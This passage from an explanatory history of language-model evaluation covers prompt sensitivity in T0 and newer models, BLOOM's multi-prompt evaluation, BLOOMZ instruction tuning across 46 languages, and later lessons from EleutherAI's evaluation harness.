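People mostly ignored irrelevant remarks and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. One template contained a remark about Middle English losing most of its inflections. T0++ had scored 72% with it, and Webson and Pavlick had written that it was "difficult to imagine" a person doing the same. People scored 79%, although on easier, hand-picked examples. On the same examples, T0++ and Flan-T5, a version of T5 instruction-tuned at Google, both scored 83%, GPT-4 scored 75% and GPT-3.5 scored 67%.

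If people cope well with irrelevant remarks, T0++'s fall to chance because of one is a weakness. Webson and Pavlick had read the earlier zero-shot results differently, counting it in the model's favour that it did worse with irrelevant templates than with instructive ones.

With misleading templates, people did what the question asked. When a template asked whether two texts had the same meaning, none of their answers matched the NLI label. T0++ and GPT-4 matched it on all five items, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 on three. Across all the misleading templates, GPT-4 was closer to people than the other models were, but its results varied widely. In the paraphrase case, the models may have tried to judge paraphrase but been too lenient. The correct answer to the paraphrase question was "no" on all five items, so a model that was too lenient would give the same answers as one doing NLI.

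A small pilot also weakens the earlier few-shot argument. Students answered 32 questions with the same instruction, and some learned after each answer whether it was correct as NLI. One who had been asked about paraphrase soon worked out the real task from this feedback. Another, asked about grammar, concluded that the question was "Is this statement true based on the context". A third was confused and did badly. Only eight students received feedback, so these results are little more than anecdotes, but they show that people can also learn to disregard an instruction when the labels contradict it.

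Webson, Loo and colleagues conclude that their earlier work had made "oversimplified assumptions" about people. The main remaining evidence from the original case against T0 is the zero-shot result with misleading instructions. Even that result may depend on the task, since NLI comes naturally when someone is given two sentences and a yes-or-no question. The participants' background may matter too. In another pilot, 29 people who had never taken part in language research followed misleading instructions more strictly than a mixed group did.

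Other researchers have found that people perform worse than assumed. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) re-examined a comprehension test on which people had seemed clearly better than models. When people could no longer look back at the text, their accuracy fell below GPT-4's.

### Do newer models follow the instruction?

Recent studies use different tasks, so they do not repeat the T0 experiment exactly. The closest evidence on irrelevant material concerns facts rather than instructions. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the best models usually disregarded irrelevant facts when drawing everyday conclusions, while smaller models scored about 75% on one such test.

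For misleading instructions there is a much closer test. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, asked five sizes of the Qwen3.5 model to do a familiar task normally, and then to choose a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment or double the answer to a sum. Their failure rate counts only questions that the model could already answer:

$$\text{failure rate} = P(\text{gives the usual answer when told not to} \mid \text{correct when asked normally})$$

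This deals with the problem of competence directly. If a model answers 80 questions correctly and gives the same answer to 60 of them when told to answer wrongly, its failure rate is 75%. These are the averages over three wordings for one dataset of each kind:

| Parameters | Reading comprehension | Film-review sentiment | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7 | 93.6 | 60.7 |
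| 2 billion | 98.0 | 84.1 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 80.7 | 36.8 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 25.1 | 49.9 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 4.2 | 8.6 | 17.7 |

The smallest models behaved much as T0 had, doing the familiar task regardless of the instruction. The largest mostly complied, though not consistently in arithmetic. Wording still mattered a great deal for mid-sized models. The 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate on sentiment had a standard deviation of 37 points across the three wordings. The study covers one family of models with their reasoning mode off, so it cannot show that size alone makes the difference. It supports Webson and Pavlick's broader point that a high score on a task is poor evidence that a model is following the instruction.

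Reasoning before answering also seems to help. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and three Chinese universities, contains 1,012 questions in Chinese and English that go against habits models learned in training, for example by asking for code without comments. In English, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 30.4% in its ordinary version and 49.2% in its reasoning version. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 2025 models, at 75.7%.

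The benchmark also tests following an odd instruction and questioning a faulty one separately. The reasoning version of Claude 4 Opus scored 90.3% when asked for deliberately wrong answers but only 29.6% on questions that needed correcting. The T0 experiments could not have detected this difference, because "yes" and "no" were the only possible answers, even for a person who thought the question was absurd. One participant in the 2023 pilot was confused by an irrelevant statement that appeared in every question, but could say so only in the survey afterwards.

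Coding models can have the opposite problem to T0's. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026), researchers gave five of them, including GPT-5.3 Codex, incorrect diagnoses of what was wrong with a program. The models followed the diagnoses and made more errors than when they worked out the problem themselves. Yet when asked whether the diagnoses were right, the same models overwhelmingly identified them as wrong. Because they carried out instructions they could recognize as bad, obeying an instruction is no better a sign of understanding than ignoring one.

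## BLOOM: evaluating a large model with many prompts

Webson and Pavlick found that changing a prompt can change a model's score for reasons that have little to do with what the prompt means. This makes it harder to report how good a model is, because the result depends partly on the wording chosen. To address this, BigScience wrote several prompts for each task when it evaluated BLOOM and published the scores for all of them.

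BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, about the same number as GPT-3, and like GPT-3 it predicts each token from the ones before it. Its training text covers 46 natural languages. About 30% of the text is English, and the few languages that contribute less than a megabyte each are all African. Any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to choose the sources and guide the processing. Training took about three and a half months on 384 graphics processors, one or two of which failed in an average week.

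BigScience released the model free of charge under a new licence with 13 restrictions on use, meant to prevent harmful applications. Le Scao and colleagues describe BLOOM as "open-access". Only the source code has a standard open-source licence.

### What the author list shows

The BLOOM paper groups its hundreds of authors by the kind of work they did. Pavlick and Webson are among the 35 "Major Contributors". People qualified if they were indispensable to BLOOM, spent more than a fifth of their time on BigScience, or both, and the list does not show which condition Pavlick or Webson met. The names are in random order except for Teven Le Scao's, which was deliberately put first, so Pavlick's fourth place does not reflect her importance.

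Pavlick and Webson also appear under evaluation and interpretability, as do Lovering and Yun. This category includes both people who helped evaluate BLOOM and people who wrote a separate paper on measuring bias in several languages. None of the four wrote that paper, so they must be listed for evaluation work. Webson also appears under prompt engineering, but that category includes everyone who wrote the T0 paper, so the credit may not reflect any additional work on BLOOM. The list does not link any of the four to a particular experiment.

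An undated list of BigScience working groups lists Pavlick as one of seven chairs of the evaluation group and the only chair of its subgroup on few-shot generalization, which Webson and Yun joined. She was also a member of the group that organized the workshop. The list describes chairs as "evolving" and is not entirely consistent, since it gives two chairs for prompt engineering in one place and none in another.

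If nobody else in a group was active, its chairs had to do at least a minimal version of the work themselves. Pavlick therefore shared responsibility for planning the evaluation, but this does not show which tests she designed or ran.

The evaluation group set out to define what makes a language model "good". It collected existing tests in a spreadsheet and planned to select only a few, so that a change in any score would be easy to interpret. Pavlick's subgroup handled tests of how well a model generalizes beyond its training data. One idea was to give a model examples from Wikipedia and then test it on biomedical text, but the BLOOM paper reports no test of this kind. The group also seems to have changed its software plans. It planned to finish its own evaluation scripts in October 2021 (BigScience, 2021), but the published results come from an extension of an existing library.

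### Reasonable prompts instead of the best ones

Researchers can make a model look better by trying many prompts and reporting the one that works best, as the T0 team believed OpenAI had done with GPT-3. Le Scao and colleagues decided against this. Other researchers cannot easily reproduce a search by trial and error, and the best result is a poor guide to what a new user will get. The test is also not truly zero-shot, because comparing prompts requires labelled examples.

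BigScience's volunteers therefore wrote BLOOM's test prompts before its release and did not refine them by trying them on a model. A prompt only had to be a way of asking for the task that a person would find reasonable. As with T0, many volunteers wrote prompts in PromptSource, and several others reviewed each one. As a result, the prompts varied a good deal in length and style.

To run the tests, the team connected PromptSource to the Language Model Evaluation Harness, EleutherAI's library for running many tests on many models. For tasks with fixed answers, the harness used rank classification, as the T0 team had. The team released the combined software and all the prompts, including those for tasks it lacked the resources to run.

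It is unclear how much Webson and Pavlick's study influenced this. Le Scao and colleagues credit "recent research on the impact of prompting" for the decision to vary the prompts, but they do not say which research and do not cite the study. However, two of the five prompts for each entailment dataset use questions from it, "Can we infer that" and "Are we justified in saying that", with the possible answers added at the end. The BLOOM paper does not say who contributed these prompts, so the overlap is suggestive at most.

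### How much the wording mattered

For classification, the team used seven tasks from SuperGLUE, a collection of English tests that includes RTE and CB. They left out the other tasks because those would have needed about ten times as much computing as the seven combined. For each task, they picked five prompts at random and gave the same five to every model. The published charts show six of the seven tasks and omit RTE, so BLOOM's scores cannot be compared with the RTE results for T0 and GPT-3.

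Without examples in the prompt, BLOOM scored well above chance on CB and on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. It also showed slight ability on two small diagnostic sets for entailment. On the other tasks, some prompts gave better scores, but the average across prompts was close to chance. Le Scao and colleagues conclude that the better scores were mostly luck.

If a model guessed the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, once with each of five prompts, each score would typically be within about five points of 50%, but the best of the five would average about 56%. Anyone who published only the best score would be reporting luck as ability. T0 was the only model that did well across the tasks, as expected after instruction tuning.

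Adding one worked example to the prompt made the scores less variable and raised them slightly, though not on every task. BLOOM gained more than comparable models. Without an example, it had generally scored below OPT, a mainly English model of almost the same size from Meta, but with one it was ahead on four tasks and level on the other two. Le Scao and colleagues suggest that an example may help a multilingual model identify which language to use.

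Wording had a much larger effect on translation. The table gives BLEU scores for four templates, first with no example and then with one. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human one. The templates appear in their English-to-French form.

| Template | English to French | French to English | English to Hindi | Hindi to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
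| Given the following source text in English: {sentence}, a good French translation is: | 15.4 → 36.4 | 14.2 → 36.6 | 1.9 → 14.5 | 10.2 → 24.6 |
| What is the French translation of the sentence: {sentence}? | 7.9 → 32.6 | 12.7 → 33.1 | 0.3 → 6.5 | 0.7 → 10.0 |
| if the original version says {sentence}; then the French version should say: | 22.0 → 34.2 | 26.8 → 35.4 | 2.0 → 14.0 | 11.5 → 25.8 |
| English: {sentence} = French: | 14.9 → 27.8 | 15.5 → 34.5 | 6.8 → 13.6 | 12.1 → 25.0 |

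When BLOOM translated from English to French with no example in the prompt, the best template scored almost three times as high as the worst, a plain question that many users would probably have typed. Le Scao and colleagues write that the third template was "consistently better", but it scored highest in only three of the eight comparisons. The fourth template, which they describe as very poor, was the best for translating both to and from Hindi with no example. A team that had tuned its prompt on French would therefore have chosen badly for Hindi.

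Adding one example to the prompt raised every score in the table. For French, even the worst template with an example beat the best template without one. The example narrowed the gap between templates for French but widened it for Hindi, entirely because the plain-question template still scored so poorly there. The other three templates scored within about a point of each other.

Many of the low scores arose because BLOOM wrote in the wrong language or kept writing after it finished the translation, not because it was unable to translate. In a separate test on informal dialogues, which used the fourth template and one example, the team raised the English-to-French score from 5.7 to 37.6 by cutting off everything after the translation.

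For Flores-101, its broadest translation test, the team used only the fourth template, with one example, instead of varying the prompts as it did elsewhere. BLOOM scored 45.0 from English to French but only 2.6 from English to Yoruba. These scores don't show how much another wording would have changed the results.

Le Scao and colleagues also conclude that training on many languages did not limit BLOOM's performance in English. The SuperGLUE results support this, but the results from HELM, which gave each model five examples in English, are less favourable. BLOOM came tenth of 28 models in accuracy on HELM, roughly level with the original GPT-3 and behind OPT. By 2026, newer open multilingual models such as the Qwen family were far more capable, and BLOOM was mainly of interest as an unusually well-documented public project.

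### BLOOMZ: T0's method in 46 languages

BLOOM's average scores were near chance, which left much room for instruction tuning to improve them. Muennighoff and colleagues, who included Webson and Zheng-Xin Yong from Brown, applied T0's method to BLOOM and called the result BLOOMZ. They extended P3 with 30 multilingual datasets and new kinds of task, such as translation and writing programs. The resulting collection, xP3, covers the same 46 languages as BLOOM, and 39% of it is English. The prompts are all in English, even when the text they refer to is not.

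As with T0, the model learned only to produce the answer, not the prompt. Answers ranged from one token to hundreds, so the team divided the loss, the quantity that training reduces, by the length of the answer:

$$\text{loss}(x, y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the correct answer, which has $T$ tokens. Without the division, a translation of 100 tokens would influence training far more than a one-word answer to a multiple-choice question.

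The team kept NLI, coreference resolution and sentence completion out of training. For each test, they chose five prompts at random, without tuning them, and took the median score for each language. BLOOM scored close to chance, which is 33% for XNLI, a multilingual NLI dataset, and 50% for the other three tests below. The table gives averages across languages for BLOOMZ and mT0. The team made mT0, which has 13 billion parameters, by giving Google's multilingual version of T5 the same training.

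| Test | BLOOMZ, English prompts | BLOOMZ, machine-translated prompts | mT0, English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (entailment) | 53.0 | 37.6 | 48.2 |
| XCOPA (sentence completion) | 72.5 | 70.0 | 81.4 |
| XStoryCloze (sentence completion) | 81.7 | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| XWinograd (coreference) | 60.1 | 58.5 | 70.5 |

BLOOMZ was much better than BLOOM on all three kinds of task. Even a version trained only on P3, which is entirely English, improved by more than 50% on sentence completion in other languages. But on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, Le Scao and colleagues report that the share of problems solved on the first attempt fell from 15.5% to 12.1%, perhaps because xP3 contains little straightforward code completion.

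The smaller mT0 beat BLOOMZ on three of the four tests. Muennighoff and colleagues attribute this to mT0's encoder-decoder design, its training to fill in missing text, and its longer pretraining, on a trillion tokens compared with 366 billion for BLOOMZ. BigScience had chosen a decoder-only design for BLOOM because such models did best immediately after pretraining. That may have been the wrong criterion for a model that would be instruction-tuned, although the difference in pretraining makes the comparison uncertain.

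BLOOMZ also provides evidence on the disagreement between the T0 and FLAN teams about small models. The FLAN team had found that instruction tuning harmed models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. BLOOM is decoder-only, like FLAN, yet instruction tuning improved even the 560-million-parameter version. Larger versions gained more. A small decoder-only model can therefore benefit from instruction tuning, at least if its performance starts close to chance.

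Translating the prompts lowered BLOOMZ's XNLI score by 15 points but made little difference on the other tests. Target words may be part of the reason. On XNLI the possible answers are mostly words such as "yes", "no" and "maybe", which are part of the prompt, while on the other tests they usually come from the dataset. This explanation would fit Webson and Pavlick's finding that models are very sensitive to target words, but the experiment did not vary the answers separately from the question.

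The team also trained a version of BLOOMZ on machine-translated prompts. This raised its XNLI score on human-translated prompts from 40.4% to 43.9%, but lowered its score on English prompts from 53.0% to 49.0%. (The paper's text and table give slightly different figures.)

BLOOMZ improved on XNLI even in languages that BigScience had not meant to include in the training data. Thai, for example, made up about 0.006% of a sample of BLOOM's training text, which suggests about 20 million tokens in all. The authors suspect that the model learned skills that do not depend on a particular language. They also consider another explanation, that a model can beat chance on XNLI with little or no understanding of the language. They checked whether the amount of overlap between the two sentences in each example gave away the answer. The overlap differed between labels, but probably not by enough to explain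 the result.

### What became of the evaluation tools

Pavlick and Lovering later helped write *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which describes what the developers of EleutherAI's harness learned from three years of testing models. The paper begins with what it calls the "Key Problem", which is that a correct answer can take many forms, and the best automatic tools for recognizing that two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem by fixing the possible answers, but the wording of the prompt still matters, and the paper cites Webson and Pavlick's study among the evidence.

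They also report their own results on ARC, a set of school science questions, most with four options. One format, which they call "cloze", shows only the question and compares the probabilities of the full answers. The other lists the options and compares the probabilities of their letters. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with the first format and 72.4% with the second. The older GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 38.0% to 26.6%, which is close to guessing. On an easier set of questions, its score fell from 72.4% to 26.5%.

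GPT-NeoX's answers showed that it was failing to follow the format. According to the paper, if the lettered format had been standard when GPT-NeoX was new, researchers might have concluded that its training data was worthless and wasted a great deal of time and computing on the wrong problem. The gap between two models can also depend on the format. Mistral-7B was ahead of GPT-NeoX by 12 points with one format and by 46 with the other.

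In the latest version of the paper, Biderman and colleagues write that most BigScience papers, including those on T0, BLOOM and BLOOMZ, used the workshop's multi-prompt software to report a range of scores. EleutherAI's harness now supports PromptSource and BigScience's other additions directly, so researchers no longer need a separate version to test many prompts.

The software has lasted better than the practice of evaluating models with many prompts. The harness gives each task one default prompt, and users who want several have to set them up. When the people who train large models agree on a procedure, the harness's developers make it the default, partly because those people are hard to influence and partly because nobody else can test many of their models. This makes results from different laboratories easier to compare, but the default then comes from companies with an interest in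 high scores, whereas BigScience wanted prompts that an ordinary user might write.

By default, the harness reports a margin of error, which it calculates by repeatedly resampling the test questions. This estimates how much a score would change with different questions of the same kind. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover different wordings of the prompt. A model could have a narrow margin of error with the default prompt and still do much worse when the same questions are worded differently.
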